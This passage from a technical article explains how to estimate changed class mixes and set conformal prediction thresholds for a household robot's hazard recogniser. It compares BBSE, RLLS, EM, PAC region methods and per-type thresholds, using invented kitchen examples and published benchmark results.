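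They then set the old mix to the average calibrated probability of each type in the labelled data, instead of counting the labels. The two can differ if the calibration is imperfect. With the average and enough data, EM stays at the old mix when nothing in the home has changed, whereas with the label counts, a bias in the model can move the estimate even then.

The constants may be especially useful for a general-purpose vision-language model that the developers did not train. The hazard frequencies implied by its probabilities depend on its training data, and may differ greatly from those in the developers' calibration mix. A constant for each type can correct this, because changing the mix multiplies the odds between two types by the same factor for every image.

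### Comparisons on images, molecules and text

The table shows some of the results from Alexandari and colleagues. Each figure is the median, over repeated trials, of the mean squared error in the class ratios, so lower is better. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and both tests used the strongest of three random shifts. The last two columns come from eye scans graded on a five-level scale, from healthy to severe diabetic retinopathy. The healthy share changed from 73% to either 50% or 90%.

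| Method | CIFAR-10, 2,000 labelled | CIFAR-100, 7,000 labelled | Eye scans, 50% healthy, 500 labelled | Eye scans, 90% healthy, 500 labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSE, top answers | 0.0044 | 0.83 | 1.84 | 0.319 |
| RLLS, top answers | 0.0041 | 0.46 | 1.08 | 0.051 |
| RLLS, bias-corrected probabilities | 0.0028 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.038 |
| EM, uncalibrated | 0.0105 | 1.80 | 0.35 | 0.090 |
| EM, temperature scaling | 0.0094 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.081 |
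| EM, bias-corrected | 0.0004 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.023 |

EM with bias-corrected probabilities had the lowest error in three of the four tests and came close in the fourth. Without calibration, EM was the worst method on both sets of photographs. Its lead also depends on the size of the shift. RLLS was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100 when the shift was mild and there were 10,000 labelled examples (an error of 0.073 compared with 0.088).

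The third test is most like the kitchen, because the harmless type became less common and the labelled set was small. All the methods did poorly. The true ratios were about 0.7 for healthy eyes and 1.9 for each grade of disease. A mean squared error of 0.40 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6 in each ratio, and BBSE's error of 1.84 corresponds to about 1.4. A robot developer with a few hundred labelled episodes should expect rough estimates, even with the best method.

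Garg and colleagues confirmed the advantage of calibrated maximum likelihood on synthetic data and two image datasets, where its mean squared error was two to ten times lower than that of the alternatives. To find the source of this advantage, they also ran maximum likelihood with only the information in the confusion matrix. This version was about as accurate as BBSE, so the advantage must come from the more detailed probabilities, and the choice between solving equations and maximising a likelihood makes little difference.

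The more recent solubility test by Lee and colleagues, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. Its maximum likelihood estimates also used bias-corrected temperature scaling. But Li, Han and Ma (2026) report in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* that confusion-matrix methods are still the most widely used, because they do not rely on calibrated probabilities.

Less of this research uses language data. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) includes news articles among its five datasets, and Li and colleagues tested news articles, news with pictures, and driving scenes. Both teams used confusion matrices and focused on confidence intervals for the ratios, so their experiments do not show which estimator works best on text. Researchers are also adapting vision-language models to changing mixes. For example, *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online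 Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) does this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. None of these tests involved a household robot.

If the recogniser outputs probabilities, it seems best to calibrate them with bias correction, run EM, and check the result against BBSE. If the two estimates differ by more than sampling error can explain, the calibration may have failed or behaviour within a type may have changed. If the developers can only see the model's answers, as with some commercial language models, they can still use BBSE and RLLS.

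### When the mix cannot be recovered

Like reweighting, these methods need every type in the home to occur in the calibration data. The confusion matrix has no column for an unrecorded type, such as gas leaks. Scenes with gas leaks still produce predictions, mostly "none" if the leak is invisible, and the methods attribute these scenes to the known types. The error doesn't show up in BBSE's fit, because BBSE solves as many equations as it has unknowns and can usually match the counts exactly.

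The confusion matrix must also be invertible, which in practice means that the recogniser's predictions must be distributed differently for each type. Suppose the developers divide "poison" into bleach and drain cleaner, and the recogniser gives the same answers in the same proportions for both. The two columns of the matrix are then identical. The developers can estimate that poisons make up 40% of scenes, but any split of that 40% between bleach and drain cleaner fits the data equally well, however much data they collect.

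Columns that are almost identical are more dangerous, because the system of equations has a solution but a very unstable one. In an invented example, the recogniser answers "bleach" for 36% of bleach scenes and 34% of drain cleaner scenes, and "drain cleaner" for 34% and 36%. It gives each of its other answers equally often for both. Bleach and drain cleaner each make up 20% of the scenes in the home. If chance leads the robot to log five of the 500 episodes as bleach instead of drain cleaner, the estimated shares change from 20% each to 70% for bleach and −30% for drain cleaner. Setting the negative share to zero still leaves the estimate for bleach far too high.

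Merging the two types solves this problem. Their combined share is 40% in both solutions, because the five episodes count as poisons either way. Lipton and colleagues recommend merging when the confusion matrix is degenerate, and note that the frequencies of the remaining types can still be estimated accurately. The merged type then gets a single class ratio, which is safe if bleach and drain cleaner also have similar nonconformity scores. If drain cleaner scores much higher and accounts for most of the increase, the shared ratio underweights its scores, and the threshold will be too low.

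A recogniser's probabilities can sometimes distinguish a type that its top answers miss. A recogniser trained on few examples of drain cleaner may never give it as the top answer, which leaves a row of zeros in the confusion matrix. But it may still assign drain cleaner a higher probability when it is present, say 15% instead of 3%. Lipton and colleagues suggest building the matrix from average probabilities in such cases.

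Developers can check for these problems before the robot enters a home, because the confusion matrix comes entirely from labelled calibration data. The usual measure is the matrix's smallest singular value, which is zero if the types cannot be separated. This value appears in the denominator of the error bounds for BBSE and RLLS. For a perfect recogniser it equals the calibration share of the rarest type, which is 0.10 in the kitchen example. The actual recogniser's value is about 0.07. If the value falls below a chosen limit, Lipton and colleagues propose leaving the ratios at one, which means applying no correction. For a hazard recogniser, merging types or setting separate thresholds would be safer.

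### What the robot has to log

For each episode, the robot needs to log the predicted type for BBSE, or a probability for every type for EM, but it doesn't have to keep the images. The log should also identify the model version, prompt and settings, because an update can change how often the recogniser confuses two types. The developers would then have to compute a new confusion matrix before using the new predictions.

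Episodes must be defined the same way in the home as in the calibration data. A camera that films a pan for a minute produces hundreds of images of one scene, and counting each one as an episode would make heat look far too common. Near-identical images also add little information. If 500 entries were ten such images of each of 50 scenes, the part of the standard deviation caused by the home's sample would rise from 3.1 to about 10 percentage points.

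Si and colleagues formally require the unlabelled episodes to be independent draws from the home's distribution. Developers therefore can't estimate the mix from only the episodes in which the robot asked for help, even though the person's answer often reveals the true type. The robot asks only when it is unsure, and it is unsure about some types more often than others, so these episodes don't reflect the home's overall mix.

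Suppose the robot asks about 20% of harmless scenes, 40% of heat scenes and 70% of poison scenes. Out of 1,000 scenes in the invented home, it would ask about 80 harmless scenes, 80 with heat and 280 with poison. Poisons make up 64% of these 440 labelled episodes, although their true share is 40%. Using only the unlabelled predictions from these episodes would not fix the problem, because the recogniser makes different errors in scenes that are difficult for it, so the ordinary confusion matrix would not apply.

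The labels are still useful if the developers compare the home's counts with the questions the robot would have asked at the same threshold in calibration. Per 1,000 calibration episodes, it would have asked about 140 harmless scenes, 80 heat scenes and 70 poison scenes. Dividing the home's counts by these gives 0.571, 1 and 4, which are the correct class ratios. This works because, under label shift, the robot asks about the same fraction of each type of scene in the home as in calibration. But the developers can only know that the 440 questions came from 1,000 scenes if the robot also logged the 560 scenes in which it did not ask.

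## How much of the guarantee survives estimation error

The reweighting theorem assumes known class ratios, but a household robot only has estimates of them. With estimates, coverage approaches the target as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow, but it isn't guaranteed at any particular sample size. In the invented example below, a robot that has logged 100 episodes in its home could have a miss rate of 14.7% instead of 10%. Two newer methods restore a guarantee for finite samples by allowing for every plausible set of ratios. They are only worthwhile with thousands of episodes, so a developer with a few hundred will usually do better with a separate threshold for each type.

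Li and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times with a 90% target. Coverage centred on 90% when they used the true ratios, but fell significantly below it when they estimated the ratios from 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled episodes, even though the estimates were correct on average.

### From sampling error to missed hazards

In a hypothetical example with two types of scene, a detector raises an alarm in 80% of scenes with a hazard and 10% of safe scenes. If it raises an alarm in a fraction r of the scenes in a home, the adjusted count estimates the share of hazardous scenes as (r − 0.1)/0.7. With r = 0.31, the estimate is 30%.

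The alarm rate r varies by chance, and dividing by 0.7 magnifies the variation. With 500 episodes, the standard error of r is √(0.31 × 0.69 / 500), or 2.1 percentage points. Dividing by 0.7 gives 3.0 points, so the 95% interval is about 30% ± 6 points. With 100 episodes, it is ± 13 points.

A weaker detector that finds 60% of hazards and raises false alarms in 30% of safe scenes magnifies errors in r by 1/(0.6 − 0.3), or about 3.3, instead of 1.4. It would need about 3,000 episodes to match what the better detector achieves with 500.

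These intervals treat the detector's error rates as known. The last column of the table adds the uncertainty from measuring them on 400 labelled episodes, of which 40 contain a hazard.

| Detector (hazards found / false alarms) | Episodes in the home | 95% interval, error in r only | 95% interval, all sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 10% | 500 | ± 6 points | ± 8 points |
| 80% / 10% | 100 | ± 13 points | ± 14 points |
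| 60% / 30% | 500 | ± 14 points | ± 24 points |
| 60% / 30% | 100 | ± 32 points | ± 37 points |

Suppose the robot's recogniser gives hazards the same score distribution as poisons in the running example, and safe scenes the same distribution as "none". The detector supplies only the class ratios. The next table shows the effect of using a wrong estimate in a home where the true hazard share is 30% and the developers aim for a 10% miss rate.

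| Estimated hazard share | Threshold | Actual miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.01 | 14.7% |
| 24% | 1.17 | 11.9% |
| 30% | 1.32 | 10.0% |
| 36% | 1.46 | 8.5% |
| 43% | 1.63 | 7.1% |

The formula for the damage done by an uncorrected shift also explains these numbers, with the estimated mix q̂(y) in place of the calibration mix:

actual miss rate − target = Σ (q(y) − q̂(y)) · m(y).

At the threshold of 1.17, the recogniser misses 34% of hazards and 2% of safe scenes. The estimated share of hazards is six points too low, which makes the overall miss rate 0.06 × (0.34 − 0.02), or 1.9 points, too high. An estimate six points too high lowers the miss rate by only 1.5 points, because the higher threshold brings the miss rates for hazards and safe scenes closer together. Errors in an unbiased estimate therefore don't quite cancel out.

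In this example, the average miss rate over many robots with 100 logged episodes each would still be only about 10.2%. The main harm from estimation error is that the miss rate varies between robots. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation with five types. At a sample size of 50, coverage averaged 89.7% with estimated ratios and 90.1% with the true ratios, but it varied about 50% more between repetitions when the ratios were estimated.

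Lee and colleagues likewise report that estimated ratios recovered coverage lost to label shift in their solubility tests. But on N24News, a collection of news articles with pictures in 24 categories, Li and colleagues found undercoverage in the most extreme shifts they tried, even with estimation samples of 1,000 to 8,000. With ten types, shifts this severe leave one type with more than 90% of the new mix on average. A household is unlikely to change that much, so the result is less worrying for household robots.

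*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* studies the limiting distribution of coverage under estimated input weights, which a 2024 paper had named as an open problem. Such large-sample results describe the size of the error more precisely, but a developer with 40 poison episodes needs an error bound for a sample of that size. Li and colleagues point out that the published bounds for BBSE and RLLS contain constants that nobody can calculate from the data, so they don't provide one.

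### A guarantee for one robot

Si and colleagues also aim to control the variation between robots, using a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee: coverage is at least 1−ε with probability at least 1−δ over the data used to set the threshold. With ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, at most one developer in 20 would get a robot with a miss rate above 10%. The ordinary conformal guarantee would allow half of the robots to have a miss rate of 12% and the other half 8%. They recommend the PAC version where even a slight excess of errors is a serious safety concern, which is the case for a robot that handles bleach.

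Suppose first that the ratios are known. The method randomly discards some calibration episodes so that the rest form a sample from the home. It keeps an episode of type y with probability w(y)/b, where b is the largest ratio. In the three-type kitchen, the ratios are 4 for poison, 1 for heat and 0.571 for no hazard, so the method keeps all 40 poison episodes, about 20 of the 80 heat episodes and about 40 of the 280 without a hazard. These roughly 100 episodes match the home's mix of 40% poison, 20% heat and 40% no hazard.

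A binomial calculation then gives the number of misses allowed in this sample. If the true miss rate were 10%, the probability of four or fewer misses in 100 episodes would be 2.4%, and the probability of five or fewer would be 5.8%. With δ = 0.05, the threshold may therefore exclude at most four correct answers. In the kitchen this typically gives a threshold of about 2.3, compared with 1.65 for ordinary reweighting, and an overall miss rate of about 5%. The robot has to ask more questions under the stronger guarantee, partly because the method throws away three quarters of the calibration data.

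*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* raises the coverage target of the weighted threshold by an explicit amount, which gives a PAC guarantee without discarding data.

### Intervals around the ratios

The method of Si and colleagues replaces each unknown ratio with an interval and then prepares for the worst case.

1. Compute a binomial confidence interval for every entry C(i, j) of the confusion matrix and every frequency q(i) of a predicted type. They use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are valid for any sample size. With K types there are K² + K intervals, and each gets an equal share of δ, with one more share reserved for the threshold. Three types require 12 intervals, so with δ = 0.05 each interval has to hold with probability 99.6%.
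2. Solve Cw = q by Gaussian elimination, the textbook method of subtracting multiples of one equation from the others until one unknown is left. At every step, compute the lowest and highest values that the intervals allow. The result is a lower and an upper limit for each ratio, and together these form a box.
3. Compute the threshold for the ratios in the box and use the highest one. The random numbers that decide which episodes to keep stay the same throughout.

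If the box contains the true ratios, the highest threshold is at least as high as the one the developers would have chosen if they had known those ratios. The PAC guarantee then still holds, provided that the label shift assumption is correct.

The second step can fail when the detector is poor. Elimination divides by numbers such as the share of episodes that contain a hazard and trigger an alarm. Already wide intervals grow at each step, and if a divisor's interval reaches zero, the ratio has no upper limit. This happens with the weaker detector in the two-type example when there are 400 labelled episodes.

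### Constraints instead of elimination

Li and colleagues keep the first step but avoid solving the equations. For a given set of ratios, they ask whether any confusion matrix and any frequencies within the intervals could have produced them. Because ratios cannot be negative, this is true exactly when two inequalities hold for each predicted type i:

Σ C_high(i, j) · w(j) ≥ q_low(i)
Σ C_low(i, j) · w(j) ≤ q_high(i),

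where the sums run over the true types j. The first inequality rules out ratios too small to explain the predictions, and the second rules out ratios that are too large. Since all the inequalities are linear, a computer can find the smallest and largest possible value of each ratio by linear programming, with two programmes per type.

Li and colleagues proved that the resulting intervals are never wider than those from elimination. Elimination can use the upper limit of an entry in one step and the lower limit of the same entry in another, although the entry has only one true value. In their two-type illustration, elimination gives a lower limit of 0.111 for the second ratio, but no matrix within the intervals gives a value below 0.118.

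In the simulations, intervals from elimination were typically about 1.2 times as long as those from linear programming for two types, and nearly 2,000 times as long for 200. Linear programming took 1.7 seconds for 500 types, so computing time is no reason to prefer elimination.

The threshold is the highest value the weighted conformal rule gives over all plausible ratios, as before. Coverage is then at least 1 − α − δ, because an error can occur only if the true ratios lie outside the region or the conformal set misses the answer. Like the original guarantee, this one holds on average, but there is also a PAC version.

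The region defined by the inequalities is smaller than the box around it, because it excludes combinations such as every ratio being high at once. Finding the exact highest threshold in this region can take a very long time, so the experiments approximated it from 1,000 random points. These points may miss the maximum, so the guarantee covers the threshold from the box but not the approximate threshold from the smaller region.

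### Tests on large datasets

Si and colleagues tested their method 100 times on each of five datasets. They chose δ = 0.0005 so that, with 95% probability, the miss rate would stay below the limit in all 100 tests on a dataset. The table lists the larger shifts.

| Dataset | Types | Labelled | Unlabelled | Main change in the mix | Allowed miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease survey | 2 | 42,000 | 42,000 | 6% to 36.4% | 10% |
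| News articles | 4 | 26,000 | 12,800 | 7.7% to 62.5% | 5% |
| Chest X-rays | 6 | 67,200 | 35,200 | 4.5% to 44.5% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 27,000 | 19,997 | 10% to 40% | 10% |
| Entity-13 photographs | 13 | 52,000 | 21,000 | 7.7% to 43.7% | 10% |

The method satisfied the PAC guarantee in every test. A version that treated the estimated ratios as exact violated it on the heart and Entity-13 data. Ordinary reweighting, which is designed only for average coverage, also violated it on Entity-13. The method's prediction sets were smaller than those from a cruder but safe method, which divides the allowed miss rate by the largest plausible ratio. But when the share of one CIFAR-10 type rose only from 10% to 18.2%, the two methods gave sets of similar size. All five datasets are also far larger than the set of 400 episodes that KnowNo's developers labelled.

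Li and colleagues used calibration sets of 5,000 examples for their main benchmarks, which covered news, handwritten digits and photographs. On N24News, their approximate threshold kept coverage above 90%, and its prediction sets were close in size to those from the true ratios. The other benchmarks showed similar trends. Boxes computed by either linear programming or elimination gave considerably larger prediction sets. Their five-type simulation shows how much set size increases with the safer methods. Each table cell gives the coverage and the average number of answers in a set.

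| Sample size | Estimated ratios | Region, approximate | Box from linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.7% / 1.61 | 93.6% / 1.85 | 93.9% / 1.87 |
| 500 | 90.1% / 1.62 | 93.5% / 1.84 | 94.0% / 1.87 |
| 5,000 | 90.1% / 1.62 | 91.9% / 1.72 | 92.8% / 1.78 |
| 50,000 | 90.1% / 1.62 | 90.7% / 1.65 | 90.9% / 1.66 |
| 100,000 | 90.0% / 1.62 | 90.5% / 1.64 | 90.7% / 1.65 |

At a sample size of 500, the box guarantees coverage but makes the average set about 15% larger. In this simulation, the estimated ratios happened to reach the target coverage without it. Most of the increase in set size disappears only at a sample size of about 50,000.

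### From Singapore to Boston

The test closest to robotics uses nuImages, a set of street photographs from self-driving research. Li and colleagues cropped out individual objects, sorted them into 15 types, and calibrated on Singapore, with Boston as the new city. Cars rose from 40% of the objects in Singapore to 56% in Boston. Trailers rose from 0.15% to 3.8%, a ratio of about 26, and the Singapore data had only 139 trailers. A household hazard that was rare in calibration but common in the home would raise the same problem of a large ratio with few calibration examples.

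Coverage was below the 90% target with both the estimated and the true ratios, so estimation error can't be the only cause. Objects of the same type probably look different in Boston, which would violate label shift, and the guarantee wouldn't apply. All three methods that allow for a range of ratios still stayed above 90%, because the ranges made the sets large enough to compensate, although they were designed only for estimation error. Of the three, the approximate threshold gave the best balance between coverage and set size.

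This safety margin shrinks with more data. When Li and colleagues deliberately violated label shift in their five-type simulation, coverage with the box was 91.7% at a sample size of 500 and 87.7% at 100,000. Coverage with the true ratios was about 87% throughout. Narrow, well-estimated intervals may therefore not protect a robot whose surroundings have changed in ways that violate label shift.

### When separate thresholds are the better choice

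Using a separate threshold for each type requires no ratios, so errors in estimating the mix can't affect the thresholds. The table compares this approach with the box method in the invented two-type home, where 30% of scenes contain a hazard. The box comes from linear programming with δ = 0.01 and α = 0.09, so that both methods guarantee 90% coverage. The calculation ignores sampling error in the scores.

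| Method | Threshold | Overall miss rate | Hazards missed | Scenes with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, true ratios | 1.32 | 10% | 30% | 38% |
| Box, 10,000 labelled and 10,000 home episodes | 1.59 | 7.4% | 23% | 50% |
| Box, 400 labelled and 500 home episodes | 2.42 | 3.3% | 11% | 76% |
| Separate thresholds | 0.72 (safe), 2.51 (hazard) | 10% | 10% | 60% |

With 400 labelled episodes, the data are consistent with any hazard ratio from about 0.8 to 8.4, although the true value is 3. Under the box method, the robot therefore has to prepare for a home in which more than 80% of scenes contain a hazard, so it asks questions about three quarters of scenes. Separate thresholds miss slightly fewer hazards and ask far fewer questions. The two methods would ask equally often at about 2,000 labelled and 2,000 home episodes. With more data than that, the box method asks less often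 than separate thresholds but still misses more hazards, because it controls only the overall miss rate.

On heart disease data with 42,000 labelled examples and two types, a PAC version of separate thresholds roughly met the target but gave larger prediction sets than the method of Si and colleagues. They attribute the larger sets to per-type coverage, which is a stronger guarantee than their setting required.

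More types make the box method harder to use. The number of intervals grows with the square of the number of types, and each interval needs a higher confidence level. Li and colleagues derive a bound on the width of their region in which the term due to labelled data grows with the fourth power of the number of types and shrinks with the square root of the sample size. In the worst case, doubling the number of types would therefore require roughly 256 times as many labelled episodes to keep that term the same. Separate thresholds would need about twice as many episodes if the types were equally common.

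Separate thresholds therefore seem clearly preferable for a hazard recogniser with two to ten types and a few hundred labelled episodes, provided each type has at least nine episodes, and ideally about 50, for a 10% miss rate. If the developers care mainly about the overall miss rate, the box method becomes attractive with a handful of types, several thousand labelled episodes and a similar number from the home. With dozens of types and fewer than about ten episodes of each, neither method gives useful sets. Merging similar types is then a better first step than trusting the estimated ratios.

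A planner that can't see the task type would have to use the highest separate threshold for every plan, which is 2.51 in this example. With a few hundred episodes, the box method gives 2.42 before any allowance for the new episode's unknown weight, so the two methods differ little. With 10,000 labelled episodes and 10,000 home episodes, the box method gives 1.59, and the robot would ask the family many fewer questions.

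## When behaviour within a type changes too

Reweighting and separate thresholds both assume that each type of episode produces the same distribution of scores in the home as during calibration. If this assumption is false, neither method can guarantee its miss rate, and unlabelled data from the home may not reveal the problem. In the invented kitchen, poisons in unfamiliar bottles raise the overall miss rate from 10% to at least 17%. The most general remedy is to label some episodes from the home.

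### How a household can break the assumption

Suppose a family moves abroad and buys bleach in bottles that are new to the recogniser. Poisons may be no more common than before, but the recogniser identifies them with less confidence, so their scores rise. Dim lighting can raise the scores of every type at once. A similar problem arises for a planner when a child starts giving the robot instructions. The child's requests may be of the same types as the parents' but worded differently, and the planner may give less confidence to the correct plan.

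A model update changes the scores even if nothing in the home has changed, because the scores depend on the model as well as the image. This violation is the easiest to repair. If the developers kept the calibration episodes, they can run the new model on them and compute new thresholds without new labels.

Developers can sometimes avoid a violation by using finer types. If "poison in daylight" and "poison in dim light" are separate types, a family that runs the robot in the evening changes only the mix of types. This works only for differences that the developers anticipated and recorded.

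### The kitchen with unfamiliar bottles

In the running example, 40% of home scenes contain a poison, and the share of poison scenes with a score above a threshold t is 0.40^t. Suppose unfamiliar bottles raise this share to 0.60^t, while harmless and heat scenes stay the same.

| Method | Threshold for poison | Poison miss rate, familiar bottles | Poison miss rate, unfamiliar bottles | Overall miss rate, unfamiliar bottles |
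|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.00 | 40% | 60% | 28.8% |
| Reweighting, true ratios | 1.65 | 22% | 43% | 18.4% |
| Separate thresholds | 2.51 | 10% | 28% | 17.1% |

The overall miss rate rises by the share of poisons in the home times the increase in their miss rate. For separate thresholds, this is 0.40 × 0.177, or about 7 percentage points. The other two types still keep their 10% miss rates under separate thresholds. To bring the poison miss rate back to 10%, the developers would have to raise its threshold to 4.51. The prediction set would then include poison whenever the recogniser gave it a confidence of at least 1%.

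The reweighted result assumes that the developers know the true mix, but unfamiliar bottles also distort their estimate of it. Suppose the recogniser now logs 50% of poison scenes as poison instead of 70%, 15% as heat and 35% as harmless. Across the home, it logs 53.0% of scenes as harmless, 24.4% as heat and 22.6% as poison. Solving the equations with the old confusion matrix gives a mix of 49% harmless, 23% heat and 28% poison, which puts poison 12 points below its true share. The developers therefore set the threshold at about 1.40 instead of 1.65, and the overall miss rate rises to 21.5%.

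### Why more unlabelled data does not help

Han and colleagues proved that if behaviour within a type can change without restriction, labelled calibration data and unlimited unlabelled data from the home are not enough to determine useful thresholds for each type. Their proof compares two possible worlds that are indistinguishable without labels from the home.

In a household version with invented figures, 10% of scenes show a clear, unlabelled bottle, and another 10% show a poison in a labelled bottle. The clear bottles contain water in world 1 and drain cleaner in world 2. The calibration data and the home's images are the same in both worlds. The recogniser gives poison low confidence for clear bottles, so the threshold for poison must be much higher in world 2 than in world 1.

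Any rule that uses only the available data has to treat the clear bottles in the same way in both worlds. In world 2, they make up half of all poisons. Even if the robot's prediction set always includes poison for the labelled bottles, it must also do so for at least 80% of the clear ones to reach 90% coverage:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

In world 1, the same rule therefore adds poison to at least 80 prediction sets per 1,000 scenes where the bottle contains water. The robot could leave poison out of these sets if it had data identifying which world it was in. More images would show more precisely how common clear bottles are, but would not show what is in them. A rule that always lists every type would be valid in both worlds, but the robot would then ask about every scene.

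The theorem allows for success without labels when developers have good reason to assume a particular kind of shift. Under label shift, for example, the contents of a bottle determine how its images are distributed, which limits the possible worlds. Han and colleagues' test of pure label shift, mentioned earlier, used 10 and 60 types. Separate thresholds for each type, set on the original data, gave coverage of 90.0% to 90.2% overall and 88.7% to 89.2% for the worst type. Input weights, which make the wrong assumption here, gave 79.9% to 86.5% for the worst type.

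### Separate thresholds under real shifts

Han and colleagues also tested shifts that changed more than the mix. Some of their data came from NTU-60, a set of recordings of people performing 60 kinds of action, which might be useful for a robot that monitors a home. For these recordings, they changed the people, the camera angle or the sensor between calibration and testing. In the image tests, they added noise to photographs (CIFAR-100), or calibrated on clip art or sketches and tested on photographs (Office-Home and DomainNet).

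The target coverage was 90%. Each cell gives the result for a single threshold, followed by the result for separate thresholds, both computed from the original data. The weakest tenth is the average coverage of the 10% of types with the lowest coverage.

| Change | Types | Overall coverage | Weakest tenth | Worst type | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU-60, new people | 60 | 88.1% / 88.1% | 73.5% / 81.0% | 69.9% / 77.2% | 3.9 / 4.7 |
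| NTU-60, new camera angle | 60 | 92.4% / 92.8% | 82.6% / 89.7% | 80.3% / 87.5% | 4.2 / 5.2 |
| NTU-60 to another sensor | 5 | 50.1% / 49.4% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.7 / 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, added noise | 100 | 83.8% / 82.4% | 56.4% / 70.6% | 38.7% / 66.9% | 2.6 / 3.6 |
| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% / 97.4% | 81.5% / 89.3% | 19.2% / 86.4% | 1.6 / 3.3 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% / 94.5% | 86.9% / 78.0% | 45.6% / 61.7% | 4.9 / 13.9 |

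Separate thresholds usually raised coverage for the worst type, but never to 90%. With the new sensor, they made almost no difference, and for at least one action, nearly every prediction set that should have included it did not. On DomainNet, they raised coverage for the worst type but lowered average coverage for the weakest tenth of types, and made the sets almost three times as large. Overall coverage was a poor indicator of these failures. On Office-Home with a single threshold, it was 98.1%, although coverage for one type was only 19.2%.

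The low figures for the weakest types partly reflect sampling error, since the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low. In a separate run with new people, even thresholds set using all the available labelled data from the new environment gave 83.6% for the weakest tenth. But sampling error cannot explain a drop to almost zero.

### A labelled audit

As a remedy, Han and colleagues propose an audit that labels a sample of episodes from the new environment and computes each type's threshold from those episodes' scores. For a household robot, someone would have to record what each scene really contained. The thresholds come from the stricter rule mentioned earlier, which works as follows for K types.

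1. Collect m independent labelled episodes of each type from the home, and sort their scores from low to high.
2. Find the smallest rank k for which a binomial variable with m trials and success probability 1−α is at least k with probability at most δ/(2K).
3. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold. If no rank qualifies, include the type in every prediction set.

With probability at least 1−δ, every type then has coverage of at least 1−α. This holds without any assumption about how the home differs from the calibration data, provided the home does not change after the audit.

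The highest possible rank is m, so a finite threshold requires (1−α)^m ≤ δ/(2K). For three types, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the condition is

0.9^m ≤ 0.05/6 = 0.0083, so m ≥ 45.4.

The developers therefore need at least 46 episodes of each type, or 138 in total. With 46 of each, the threshold is the highest of the 46 scores, so the robot will ask many unnecessary questions. The average miss rate is 1/47, or about 2%, well below the permitted 10%. With 100 episodes of each type, the threshold is the 97th lowest score, and the average miss rate rises to about 4%.

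Finding enough rare hazards can take much longer than computing the thresholds. Collecting 46 poisons by random sampling would take about 115 scenes on average in the home with many poisons, but about 2,300 in the earlier home, where only 2% of scenes contain a poison. Han and colleagues illustrate the same problem with 345 types, the most common ten times as frequent as the rarest. They drew enough labels at random to give every type the required 91 if all types had been equally common, but on average 59% of the thresholds were still infinite.

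The family could speed this up by showing the robot their cleaning products. But 46 pictures of one bottle would not be 46 independent episodes, and arranged scenes may be easier for the robot to recognise than the ones it normally encounters.

A small audit can also give worse coverage than old calibration data. In the separate run with new people, ordinary conformal thresholds from 19 labelled examples per type gave 75.7% coverage for the weakest tenth, against 79.3% for thresholds from the original people. The new data did better only once there were about 42 examples per type. The stricter rule needed 74 per type to give finite thresholds for all 60 actions. Its prediction sets were 4.4 times as large as the ordinary rule's on the same data with 79 examples per type, and 2.3 times as large with 149.

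In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) train a second model on half of the labelled data from the new environment to predict when the original model's top answer will be wrong. With two types, they turn this prediction directly into new probabilities. If the original model answers "safe" and the second model gives that answer an 80% chance of being correct, the new probabilities are 80% for safe and 20% for hazard. They then calibrate a threshold on the other half of the data.

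This guarantees overall coverage in the new environment, even if the second model is poor. In another version, Zhou and colleagues group episodes by predicted reliability, for example above and below 70%, and guarantee coverage within each group. Neither version guarantees coverage for poisons. A group with low predicted reliability that contains many difficult heat scenes and a few poisons could meet its target even if the robot missed every poison. The method is more useful when developers have too few labels for each type but enough for an overall target.

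### Noticing a violation

Sometimes the robot's log is enough to show that something other than the mix has changed. In the running example, the recogniser logs poison in 4% of harmless scenes, 5% of heat scenes and 70% of poison scenes, so its overall rate should be between 4% and 70% for any mix. Even a home without poisons should produce about 20 false alarms in 500 scenes. If the recogniser logs poison in only two of 500 scenes in a dark kitchen, a change in the mix can't explain the result. The difference is too large to be chance, even though the 4% figure comes from only 280 calibration scenes.

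In the equations for the class ratios, such an impossible result appears as a negative ratio, so developers who set negative ratios to zero may discard a warning. But as the unfamiliar bottles showed, a violation can also produce an ordinary-looking mix. Developers can make the check more sensitive by also logging how confident the recogniser was. Three types and two levels of confidence give six frequencies, five of which can vary freely because they must add up to one. The mix has only two free shares, which leaves three ways for the frequencies to fail to fit any mix. For example, if the recogniser is rarely confident about the new bottles, it may log many poisons with low confidence and few with high confidence, a combination that no mix could produce.

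A more general check compares the calibration images with the home's images. A change in the mix changes how often each image appears, so the developers first reweight the calibration images by the estimated class ratios. If label shift holds, the two sets should then have the same distribution, and a classifier trained to tell them apart should do no better than chance. If it does better, either the estimated mix is wrong or the images within a type have changed. A change in the images, such as new curtains, may be harmless. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why they predict the model's failures instead of only detecting distribution shift.

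With labelled episodes, developers can test the scores directly. If the scores have not changed, about 10% of poison scenes should be misses at the separate threshold for poison. Nine or more misses among 46 labelled poison scenes from the home would then occur only about 4% of the time. With the unfamiliar bottles, nine or more would occur about 90% of the time. This calculation treats the 10% as exact, so a real test would be somewhat less sensitive.

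### Confirming a correction one episode at a time

Labels may arrive gradually, and developers may not want to wait for a fixed number. In *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, Choi (2026) developed a test that developers can check after every labelled episode to see whether the outcomes support a correction they chose beforehand, for example from earlier unlabelled data.

For each episode, the test divides the probability that the corrected model gave to the true type by the probability that the original model gave it. This ratio equals

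w(y) / Σ w(k) · p(k|x),

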